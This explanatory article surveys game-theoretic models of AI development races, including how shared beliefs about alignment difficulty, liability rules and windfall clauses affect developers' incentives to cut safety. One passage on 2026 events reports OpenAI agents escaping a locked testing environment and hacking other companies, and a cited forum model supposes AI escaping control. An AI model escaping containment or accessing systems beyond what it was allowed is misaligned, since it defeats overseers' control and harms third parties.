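# Racing incentives among AI developers who share beliefs about the difficulty of alignment

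## What does a model of an AI race contain, and what does it mean for developers to share beliefs?

An AI race model is a small mathematical game whose players are companies or states developing advanced AI. Each player wants to finish first and can gain speed by giving up some safety. Economists, political scientists and philosophers build these models to find out when self-interested developers will run risks that all of them would rather avoid, and what might stop them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the earliest one, and new ones were still appearing in November 2026.

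Much of the danger in these games comes from alignment, the problem of making an advanced AI do what its developers intend. Nobody knows how hard that problem is. Even if every developer thought it was very hard, they might not all slow down. Whether they would depends on details that people don't usually distinguish in ordinary speech: what exactly the developers agree about, where their agreement came from, and whether each of them knows that the others agree.

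### From patent races to AI races

Models of AI races build on earlier economic models of patent races. Around 1980, economists including Loury, Lee and Wilde, Dasgupta and Stiglitz, and Reinganum modelled firms that spend money on research in the hope of getting a patent first. Doraszelski (2003) describes a large class of these models as memoryless. The waiting time until discovery follows an exponential distribution, so a firm that has done research for ten years is no closer to success than one that has just started.

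Nobody can ever pull ahead in that kind of race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) instead models firms that gain from experience. Each firm has a hazard rate μ, the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery, given that it has not made it yet, and μ grows with the time the firm has spent on research. If the patent is worth V and research costs c per unit of time, a firm expects to earn μV − c at each moment, which is a loss at first and a profit later. If the race can support one firm but not two, the slightest head start drives the follower out at once, because the follower can see that the leader will always be more likely to win. The two can still compete if the follower can leapfrog the leader, either because research comes in stages and a lucky firm can jump to the next one, or because firms see each other's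 work only after a lag.

Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, added uncertainty about how difficult the project is. A rival's early success is then both bad and good news, because the rival is ahead but the project may be easier than expected.

In all this work, the hazard is of something good, and the loser of a patent race loses only the prize and whatever it spent. AI race models add a second hazard, a catastrophe that also harms the losers. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) identifies this shared danger as the key difference from the patent literature, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also traces AI race models back to that literature, starting with Loury. Because the danger is shared, a developer that drops out of an AI race can still be harmed by its rival's mistakes, unlike a firm that leaves a patent race.

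In a few models of AI races, a developer's unsafe choices endanger only that developer. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk of disaster falls only on the developer that ignored safety. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two or more companies choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds. Only the winner can suffer a setback, and its own unsafe choices make that setback more likely. Results from these games should be applied cautiously to a catastrophe that would harm all developers.

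### The parts of a model

The models usually have two players, sometimes more. What the players choose varies. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, each team picks a level of safety once. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms decide when to stop for good. In a companion paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms set a speed from zero to one and can change it at any moment. The difference matters because a developer that moves only once cannot reward a rival for slowing down.

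The model also needs a prize and a rule for who wins it. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) gives a developer of strength x a chance of winning equal to x^α divided by the sum of every developer's x^α. The exponent α measures how much an advantage in strength improves the chance of winning. A developer that is 10% stronger than its only rival wins 52% of the time at α = 1, 72% at α = 10, and about 99% at α = 50.

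A model must also specify how much a developer loses when a rival builds safe AI first. Armstrong and his co-authors call this enmity, e. A team's own safe AI is worth 1 to it, a rival's is worth 1 − e, and a catastrophe is worth 0. At e = 1, a rival's safe AI is as bad for the team as a catastrophe.

A model must specify how bad the catastrophe is and how likely it is. The harm may be narrower than the word "catastrophe" suggests. In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, the catastrophe's only effect on the firms is to end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they also cared about the harm to society.

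The chance of catastrophe is where the difficulty of alignment enters. Modellers have expressed it in five ways.

- As a catastrophe probability. In the 2013 model a winner with safety level s causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s. This captures the temptation to cut corners, but it cannot represent a problem that stays dangerous however careful the developer is, since s = 1 always removes the risk.
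- As a cost of safety. Safe developers in *To regulate or not* pay a cost c and move at speed 1, while unsafe ones pay nothing and move faster; in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. A cost captures what caution takes away from the race, but the cost alone gives no hint of how much danger the money removes.
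- As a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time or progress, given that none has happened yet. This captures when the risk arises and lets developers respond as it grows, though the rate alone does not separate a hard problem from careless work.
- As an unknown danger threshold. Polborn supposes that some critical level of recklessness exists and that F(x) is the probability that it lies at or below x. This captures ignorance about where danger begins, but not harm that comes by degrees, because everything short of the threshold is perfectly safe.
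- As a rate of safety learning. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets the chance of an aligned AI after τ years of safety research at 1 − e^(−λτ), where e is the base of natural logarithms and not enmity. With λ = 0.1, five years of research give a 39% chance, and with λ = 0.5 they give 92%. This captures the value of waiting; it leaves out effort, since time does all the work and a developer cannot raise λ by spending more.

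An unknown threshold can be restated as a hazard rate. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. At the start, the hazard is one tenth per unit of progress. A developer that has reached 5 unharmed has ruled out half of the possibilities, so the hazard is now one fifth. In general, the hazard at x is F′(x)/(1 − F(x)), where F(x) is the probability that the threshold is at or below x and F′ is the rate at which F rises. *Racing to Ruin* uses this equivalence to model a hidden threshold as a known hazard, which ends when development stops. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, systems that are already ahead of safety research stay dangerous until that research catches up, even if development pauses.

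### What counts as a solution

To predict behaviour, modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) works through the game of Chicken, which becomes a crude model of an AI race if its strategies are relabelled. If both developers hold back, each gets 3. If one pushes ahead alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both push ahead, both get 0. The game has two equilibria in which neither developer chooses at random, and in each of them exactly one developer pushes ahead. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by pushing ahead.

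Mutual disaster is not an equilibrium either, but two rational developers can still cause it. Pushing ahead is the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back. If both are that confident, both push ahead and both get nothing. Each chose rationally given its expectations, but those expectations were wrong. A Nash equilibrium rules this out by requiring that each player's expectations match what the others do.

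Players often also have private information, in which case the right notion is a Bayesian equilibrium. Each player starts from a prior, the probability it assigns before learning anything, and revises it by Bayes' rule. Suppose two developers both begin with an even chance that alignment is hard, and each privately runs a test that gives a warning two times in three if alignment is hard and one time in three if it is easy. The probability that alignment is hard and a test gives a warning is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the probability that alignment is easy and a test gives a warning is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. If the first developer gets a warning, its estimate that alignment is hard rises to (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3. If the second gets no warning, its estimate falls to 1/3.

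A strategy in such a game is a plan for every result a developer might see, for instance "hold back after a warning, otherwise race". In a Bayesian equilibrium, each developer's plan is the best reply to the other plans, given what that developer can infer from its own result. A developer's result is also evidence about what its rival saw. After seeing a warning, the first developer should raise the probability that its rival also saw one from 1/2 to 5/9.

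### Common prior, shared belief, common knowledge

The two developers in the example have a common prior but not a shared belief. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) defines the common prior assumption as the claim that every player's beliefs come from updating the same prior. Players who then see different evidence end up with different beliefs, here two thirds and one third. If the developers compared results, the warning and its absence would cancel out, and both would return to one half.

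Lipman's own example has two players with these same numbers, two thirds and one third, but no private information. Their priors differ, and each knows it. They have no information to compare, so the disagreement persists. The agreement theorem rules out such open disagreement under a common prior. Lipman also proves that the two situations are hard to tell apart. If each player states what it believes, what it believes the other believes, and so on for any finite number of rounds, some model with a common prior fits all the answers, as long as the players regard the same states of the world as possible. No finite questionnaire given to the heads of AI companies could therefore show that they lack a common prior.

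Developers share a belief about the danger when they end up with the same probability, even if their priors differed and neither knows that they agree. A developer that started at four fifths and saw no warning would arrive at two thirds, just like the developer that started at one half and saw a warning.

Common knowledge depends on what people know about each other's knowledge. In the Stanford entry's example, students all know that their instructor will be late, but each thinks she is the only one who knows. Philosophers call this mutual knowledge. When one student says aloud that the instructor will be late, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

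Another case in the entry shows that this distinction changes what people do. Two diners have sauce on their faces. Each sees the other's face but not her own, so both know that at least one of them is messy, and neither does anything. Then the cook announces that at least one diner is messy and rings a bell. Neither diner moves. Each now reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce and reached for a napkin. When the bell rings again, both reach for napkins. Both already knew what the cook announced, but the announcement let each learn about her own face from the other's inaction.

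Players can also have common knowledge of each other's beliefs without agreeing, as Lipman's two players do. Most AI race models don't separate these conditions. The modeller writes down one probability or one hazard function and treats the whole game as common knowledge, so the developers meet all three conditions by assumption. Real developers might meet any one of them without the others.

### Beliefs about what?

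Developers can agree on one matter and be uncertain about another, and models differ a great deal in where they put the uncertainty. The three matters that come up repeatedly are how capable each developer is, how hard alignment is, and whether the rivals are rational. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), for example, varies only what states know about capabilities, which may be unknown to everyone, known privately, or public.

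| Model | What the developers agree on | What they do not know, or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The risk that goes with each level of safety | Capabilities, in two of three versions |
| Polborn | The probability distribution of the danger threshold | Where the threshold actually lies |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | The hazard at each level of technology | Whether the rival is a type that never stops, in one version |
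| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | The hazard, and the speed at which safety research advances | Capabilities a rival has built but not yet deployed, in one version |
| Tan | How bad a catastrophe would be | Whose AI is more likely to be aligned, in one version |

The first row is easy to misread. Armstrong and his co-authors argue that a team might not know its own capability because AI researchers know their resources well enough but "don't know how hard AI is". They mean the difficulty of building AI at all, not the difficulty of aligning it. The risk that follows from a given level of safety is certain in every version of their model. Their results on ignorance and danger, which are among the best known in this literature, therefore concern ignorance of who is ahead. They don't show what happens when developers are unsure, together or separately, how hard alignment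 is.

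## If all developers expect the same danger, does it deter them from racing?

Suppose two developers agree on the chance that racing will end in catastrophe, and each knows that the other agrees. In most models, a high enough chance makes it possible for both to hold back, but it rarely gives either developer a reason to drop out if it expects the other to race anyway.

### A two-player example

The numbers in this example are illustrations, not estimates. Two developers each choose once between racing and holding back. As in the 2013 model, a developer receives 1 if it wins with a safe AI and 1 − e if its rival does, where e is the enmity between them. Both receive 0 in a catastrophe. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. A developer that races alone always wins. The risk of catastrophe is p whether one or both race, and zero if both hold back.

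Suppose the rival holds back. A developer that also holds back is equally likely to get 1 or 1 − e, for an average of 1 − e/2. If it races instead, it wins for certain but enjoys the prize only if there is no catastrophe, so racing is worth 1 − p on average. Holding back is the better reply when p exceeds e/2.

If the rival races, racing as well is worth (1 − p)(1 − e/2), and holding back is worth (1 − p)(1 − e). The factor 1 − p appears in both because the developer faces the same danger either way. Racing is therefore the better reply at every risk below 100%, provided that the developer minds losing at all.

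With e = 0.5, the cutoff e/2 is 25%. Below 25%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. Above 25%, it is a stag hunt, a coordination game in which both holding back and both racing are equilibria.

The result changes if each racer adds an independent risk p of catastrophe, whether it wins or loses. Two racers then avoid catastrophe with probability (1 − p)², and a developer that drops out removes part of the danger. Racing against a rival that also races is now worth (1 − p)²(1 − e/2), while holding back is still worth (1 − p)(1 − e). Holding back is better once p exceeds e/(2 − e), which is 33% at e = 0.5. Above that level, it is the best choice whatever the rival does, so neither developer races.

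| Risk, with e = 0.5 | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back against a racer | Both race | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, shared | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.675 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40%, shared | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Coordination game |
| 40% from each racer | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.27 | No race |

In the coordination game, a developer should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will also hold back is at least (1 − p)e / (p(2 − e)). With e = 0.5, this threshold is 78% at a shared risk of 30%, 50% at a risk of 40%, and 33% at a risk of 50%. Expecting more danger therefore does deter racing here, by degrees, because each developer needs less confidence that the other will hold back.

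In this example, p is the danger of racing compared with a perfectly safe alternative. But developers who think alignment is very hard may think that careful development is dangerous too. If r is the risk when both hold back, mutual restraint is worth (1 − r)(1 − e/2). With e = 0.5, a racing risk of 40% and r = 0, restraint is worth 0.75 and racing alone is worth 0.60. If r is 30% instead, restraint is worth only 0.525, so racing alone becomes the better choice even though it is no less dangerous than before. A shared belief that alignment is hard therefore deters racing only if developers also believe that taking care would reduce the danger.

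### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) analyse a similar game. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each chooses a baseline programme or an accelerated one. Exactly one country succeeds first and gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. A country on the baseline programme has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerated rival. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives.

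A country that accelerates against a baseline rival raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c, so mutual restraint is stable when c > (0.5 − x)(A − B). With made-up values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, restraint is stable only when c is above 24. If x = 0, A = 1 and B = 1 − e, the condition becomes c > e/2, which is the cutoff from the two-player example. Once the rival has accelerated, a country loses c whatever it does, so c no longer affects its choice. The RAND model therefore has a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game but, under its main assumptions, no third case in which the race disappears. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one.

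They also study a longer game, in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Programmes can earn money along the way, and this income can be enough to make restraint stable if a country earns sufficiently more from joint restraint than from accelerating alone. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), thinks that AI companies are in a similar position. He thinks they all spend far too little on safety, and that a company that shifted resources towards it would itself benefit, because customers would adopt and buy more of its AI.

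The threat of retaliation also helps. Suppose both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. The first to accelerate gains an advantage only if AGI arrives in that same round. Otherwise, it has started a race and will eventually incur c anyway. When interim earnings are equal for all programmes, the RAND condition for restraint reduces to c > (1 − r)(0.5 − x)(A − B), where r now stands for the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. With r = 0.9, the threshold in the example above falls from 24 to 2.4. This reduction depends on each country noticing the other's acceleration in time to respond.

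In public debate, people often cite evidence for a prisoner's dilemma that would fit a coordination game equally well. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. It said that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as the classic prisoner's dilemma. But a company that refuses to slow down alone could be in either game. To tell which, one would need to know whether it would slow down if it were sure the others would too.

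A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that the race is a coordination game. If nobody builds superintelligent AI, both sides get 0. Otherwise the winner gains W and the loser loses W, unless the winner's AI escapes control. That happens with probability p, and both sides then lose kW. The expected payoff from building alone is therefore (1 − p)W − pkW. If p > 1/(1 + k), this is less than 0, so each side does better to pause when the other pauses. The threshold for p is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

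These are the payoffs of the shared-risk example in other units, with e = 2/(1 + k). So the two sides of this dispute could agree completely about the danger and still disagree about the game, because they disagree about how bad losing is compared with a catastrophe. The post responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who holds that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". That is roughly right at e = 1, where a rival's safe AI is as bad as a catastrophe. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to see a rival's win in a similar way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". The same article quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. If all of that risk came from racing,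 10% would be at the cutoff for someone with e = 0.2 and far below it for someone with e = 1.

Two replies to the post are relevant to the cutoff. One commenter pointed out that the benefit of winning might equal or exceed the harm of catastrophe. A leader who is going to die of old age could see fast AI development as the only chance to live much longer. That lowers k and raises the cutoff. The same commenter thought a victorious rival would probably leave most of the loser's values in place, which would make losing less frightening.

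The author's claim that the cutoff doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose is correct when restraint means that nobody builds the AI, since then nobody loses. In the RAND model, restraint means building it carefully. A careful country can still come second, so making second place worse raises the cutoff. Even when restraint means a complete pause, the worse it is to lose, the surer each side must be that the other will pause. With k = 9 and p = 20%, a side should pause if it is at least 44% sure that the other will. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, it needs to be 62% sure.

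Once both sides of the debate accept the payoffs, their remaining disagreement is also about trust. The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that arms control would be extremely unstable in a tight race because either side could easily break out of it. The author replies that neither side would want to break out if it were sure the other wouldn't, and that the hard part is providing that assurance. Katzke and Futerman (2025) similarly describe superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

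Some critics go further and doubt that there is any selfish reason to race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people can race without being in a game that rewards it. She compares them to rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. *The Hopium Wars* likewise describes the contest between the West and China as a suicide race, in contrast to an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser. A suicide race corresponds to p close to 100% in the two-player example. If the risk is shared, a developer facing a racer has almost nothing to gain or lose by racing. It has a solid reason to stay out only when each racer adds to the danger.

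The answer can also change when players have more options. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would give the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium of the one-shot game.

### Tan's cancellation effect

In *The Suicide Region* (December 2025, revised May 2026), Tan argues that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy first. He uses this to explain why the United States and China were speeding up AI investment while acknowledging that it might end in disaster.

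Tan compares two payoffs at the moment when one side could deploy AGI. The AGI is worth V, it is aligned with probability π, deployment costs I, and a misaligned AGI costs each side D. The side that deploys first, the leader, keeps a share 1 − S of the value, and the follower gets S. Their expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A side prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is higher. The term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs, so it cancels, leaving (1 − 2S)πV > I. Each side therefore wants to deploy first once V exceeds the preemption threshold, I/((1 − 2S)π). But the leader's payoff is positive only when V exceeds what Tan calls the survival threshold, (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

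Let I = 10, π = 0.8, S = 0 and D = 100. The preemption threshold is 10/0.8 = 12.5, and the survival threshold is (10 + 20)/0.8 = 37.5. Tan calls the range between them the suicide region. At V = 25, for instance, the leader expects 20 − 20 − 10 = −10 and the follower expects −20, so a developer expects to lose by deploying but to lose more by letting its rival deploy. Raising D to 1,000 leaves the preemption threshold at 12.5 and raises the survival threshold to 262.5, so a worse disaster widens the suicide region without slowing the race.

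The May 2026 draft contains two slips in the algebra. Its condition for the region to exist includes V, which should cancel. The region exists when the preemption threshold is below the survival threshold, which requires D > IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)), so when the winner takes everything, any positive D is enough. With S = 0.2 and the other values as before, D has to exceed about 16.7. The draft also gives the wrong sign for the effect of D on the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold, which falls by (1 − π)/((1 − S)π) for each unit increase in D. The region's width is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, so it grows at that rate, as Tan concludes.

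Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. If both countries have nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, a country that waits survives, so waiting is worth about 0. A first strike then has to pass a threshold of (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which rises with D. In a shorter piece for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he writes that nobody in an ordinary market would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but that fear of coming second changes the calculation when the winner takes all.

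### When the danger does not cancel

Tan's cancellation is algebraically correct, but it doesn't imply that danger never deters racing. Only the size of the loss cancels. Its probability, 1 − π, still matters because a misaligned AGI brings its owner no prize. If developers lower their estimate of the chance of alignment from 80% to 50%, the preemption threshold rises from 12.5 to 20.

More importantly, the follower's payoff depends on the assumption that if one side waits, the other will deploy at once. Suppose instead that the rival would deploy with probability q and that nothing happens otherwise, so that waiting is worth −q(1 − π)D when S = 0. Deploying is then better only when V exceeds (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π, and the loss D cancels only at q = 1. With D = 100, this threshold is 12.5 if the rival is certain to deploy, 25 if there is an even chance, and 37.5 if the rival will certainly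 wait. The larger D is, the less doubt about whether the rival will deploy is needed to restore the deterrent. With D = 1,000, a 10% chance that the rival will hold back is enough to triple the threshold from 12.5 to 37.5.

The cancellation also requires the rival's AGI to be exactly as risky as one's own. Waiting might give the rival time for more safety research, which would raise π by the time it deployed. If the rival's chance of alignment would be 95% and one's own is 80%, the threshold becomes (10 + 0.15 × 100)/0.8 = 31.25, and it rises with D. Tan discusses only the opposite case, in which developers think they are safer than their rivals. A larger D then speeds up the race through what he calls a saviour premium.

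Tan attributes the difference between his answer and the RAND model's to timing. Abraham and colleagues look at countries deciding whether to start a race, while Tan looks at a race in progress, where a rival's acceleration is the default. But in the RAND model, too, the shared danger no longer affects a country's choice once its rival is accelerating. Both models therefore imply the same response to a rival that is racing, but Tan assumes that the rival is racing. He relaxes this assumption when he discusses monitoring. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, he argues, the leader could ignore the preemption threshold and wait for the survival threshold, even inside the suicide region. He expects the effect to reverse near the end of the race, when learning that a rival is about to succeed could push the laggard into deploying an unsafe system first.

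Tan thinks a warning shot, an accident bad enough to frighten everyone but small enough to survive, would mostly raise estimates of D, which cancels. In Tan's view, it would lead to the cooperation many people hope for only if it led governments to change the payoffs. The prospect seems somewhat better in the two-player example, where an accident that raised the expected risk from racing from 10% to 40% would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Racing would still be an equilibrium, but mutual restraint would become one as well.

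Events in 2026 give a rough test. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. In early September, OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Days later, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the companies' proposals relied on collaboration with each other and some government regulation, and that competition, profit and opposition from President Trump stood in the way.

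Tan's model would not lead one to expect a company to pause alone. But a company whose own agents break into other firms may face costs that its rivals do not share, such as lawsuits and lost customers, and those costs do not cancel out. The pause is therefore weak evidence that fear of a common catastrophe can slow a developer down. The September endorsements look more like a coordination game, since the companies said they would like to slow down together. But an endorsement is easy to make, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also be glad if everyone slowed down.

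### Changing the payoffs

Since Tan does not expect fear to stop the race, he proposes changing what developers could lose or win. His benchmark is a planner who cares about both sides equally and so counts the disaster twice. The planner would deploy only when V exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, which is 62.5 in the numerical example.

One remedy is private liability. A developer would have to put money in a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, and would lose it if it deployed an AGI without independent safety certification. Only the leader bears this loss, so it does not cancel. Tan adds it to the leader's payoff as a loss P if the AGI is misaligned, which raises the preemption threshold at S = 0 to (I + (1 − π)P)/π. The threshold reaches the planner's level when P equals 2D, which is 200 here. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks the rule is more useful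 for smaller disasters. Partial liability still helps, since P = 50 doubles the threshold from 12.5 to 25.

The formula does not quite match the proposal. In the text, a developer loses its deposit whenever it deploys without certification, but in the formula it loses the deposit only if the AGI is misaligned. If an uncertified developer were sure to forfeit P, the threshold would be (I + P)/π, and a deposit of 40 would have the same effect as one of 200 does in the current formula.

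Liability also leaves the developers worse off than Tan's wording suggests. He writes that a deposit of 2D eliminates the suicide region. It does remove every case in which deployment is bad for the two sides combined, if the forfeited money counts as a transfer and not a loss. But at V = 62.5 the leader now expects 50 − 60 − 10 = −20, and the follower also expects −20. Each is still willing to deploy at an expected loss because it expects to do just as badly if the other deploys first.

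Sharing the prize avoids this. If the follower gets a share S, the preemption threshold reaches the planner's level at S = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D), which is 0.4 in the example. At that share and V = 62.5, leader and follower both have an expected payoff of exactly 0, so neither deploys at a loss. The required share increases with D but never reaches one half. At an equal split, nobody gains from being first and the leader alone pays I, so each side might prefer to let the other deploy first. Tan regards some excess delay as an acceptable buffer against errors in estimating D and π.

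Tan suggests that developers could share the prize through a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. In the original version, proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, the money goes to good causes, not to the losers of the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to the model by Armstrong and his co-authors. The winner pledges a fraction τ of the prize. A donation enmity d, between 0 and 1, measures how much firms dislike giving the money away. At d = 0 a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at d = 1 it is as bad as a catastrophe.

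The clause makes the outcome of the race less important to everyone, since part of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins. In effect, it multiplies the enmity between firms by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). With e = 0.5, a pledge of τ = 0.5 and d = 0.2, effective enmity falls to 0.28. In the two-player example with a shared risk, this lowers the danger at which mutual restraint becomes stable from 25% to 14%. A firm that pledges everything has no selfish reason to prefer its own victory, and in Armstrong et al.'s model it then chooses full safety.

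In a race between two firms with e = 0.5 and moderate differences in capability, Bova and colleagues calculate that both gain from pledging the entire prize as long as d is no higher than about 0.4. Their formula gives an average disaster risk of 23% without the clause, and firms are willing to give up a good deal to avoid it. Adding competitors or raising enmity makes the race more dangerous and firms more willing to sign. The shared danger therefore gives firms a reason to agree beforehand to rules that will make them careful during the race, even though the danger alone does not.

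Firms that already know who is ahead can often agree on a smaller pledge. If the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.5, and d = 0.3, a pledge of 59% leads it to choose full safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.82, because a certain but smaller prize is worth more than an even chance of a larger one. A leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway would not sign, because it has nothing to gain.

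Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only if every competitor joins, so that firms can't leave the pledge to others. They also find that firms that signed early would rarely prefer to have no clause once they learn who is ahead. Their model doesn't settle whether the winner will pay. By then the winner has a safe AI and the whole prize, and the danger that made the pledge worthwhile has passed. As O'Keefe and colleagues warned, the winner may also be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings that would enforce the pledge.

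## Does knowing more about capabilities make the race more dangerous?

Developers who agree about the danger may still know little about each other's capabilities. In a 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, developers take the fewest risks when none of them knows how capable any developer is, including itself. One might expect the opposite, because a developer that cannot see its rivals might overestimate them and rush. Armstrong and colleagues called the added risk from knowing more an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from true information. Later work supports the finding that developers are safer if they don't know their own capabilities. Whether revealing rivals' capabilities is also dangerous depends largely on how easily a small lead wins the race.

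### The 2013 model

Each of n developers has a capability x, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and μ. They all know this distribution, so they have a common prior about capabilities. Each chooses a level of safety s from 0 to 1, which gives it a score of x − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and the payoffs are 1, 1 − e and 0, as in the earlier two-player example.

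Each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one unit, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. At μ = 0.5, the weakest possible developer could overtake the strongest by giving up half a unit of safety, but at μ = 4, giving up all its safety would close only a quarter of the gap between them.

**Unknown capabilities.** If nobody knows any capability, all developers are in the same position. In the symmetric equilibrium they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally safe rival, is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the expected gain is esε/μ. But its AI is now riskier by ε, which matters in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when es/μ = 1/n, so

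s = μ/(en), or 1 if this exceeds 1.

**Private capabilities.** Now each developer knows its own x but not its rivals'. With two developers, one with capability x wins with probability x/μ, since stronger developers end up with higher scores. Cutting safety by ε therefore costs εx/μ. It also overtakes more rivals than before, because stronger developers spend part of their advantage on safety, which brings the scores closer together. If safety rises with capability at a rate s′, the cut overtakes rivals who are up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable. Gain and loss balance when es/(1 − s′) = x, which gives

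s(x) = x/(1 + e), or 1 if this exceeds 1.

With n developers, the denominator is en − e + 1. Strong developers can afford to be careful, while weak ones gamble.

**Public capabilities.** If everyone knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the two strongest developers matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can be as careful as it likes until its rival would prefer to overtake, so it chooses

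s = Δ/e, or 1 if this exceeds 1.

With e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up would get a payoff of about 0.3 by overtaking and exactly 0.3 by losing, so it stays behind. If the gap is only 0.05, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1.

The overall risk is the average of 1 − s over all the winners that chance might produce. For two developers, the three cases give:

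- Unknown: 1 − μ/(2e), or 0 once μ reaches 2e.
- Private: 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)) if μ is below 1 + e, and (1 + e)²/(3μ²) above that.
- Public: 1 − μ/(3e) if μ is below e, and e/μ − e²/(3μ²) above that.

With e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is 0% if capabilities are unknown, 33% if they are private and 42% if they are public. In the private case, the stronger of the two developers wins, and its capability averages 4/3. It chooses a safety level of half its capability, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk is one third.

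### Public information is not always the worst case

Armstrong and colleagues write that the danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Their formulas only partly support this. With two developers, an enmity of e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 50% if capabilities are unknown, 78% if each developer knows only its own, and 67% if capabilities are public. Knowing nothing is safest, but developers that know their own capabilities are less dangerous if they also know each other's. At this level of enmity, public information is the riskiest case only when μ exceeds 5/3. At e = 1, public and private information are equally risky up to μ = 1, and public information is riskier above that.

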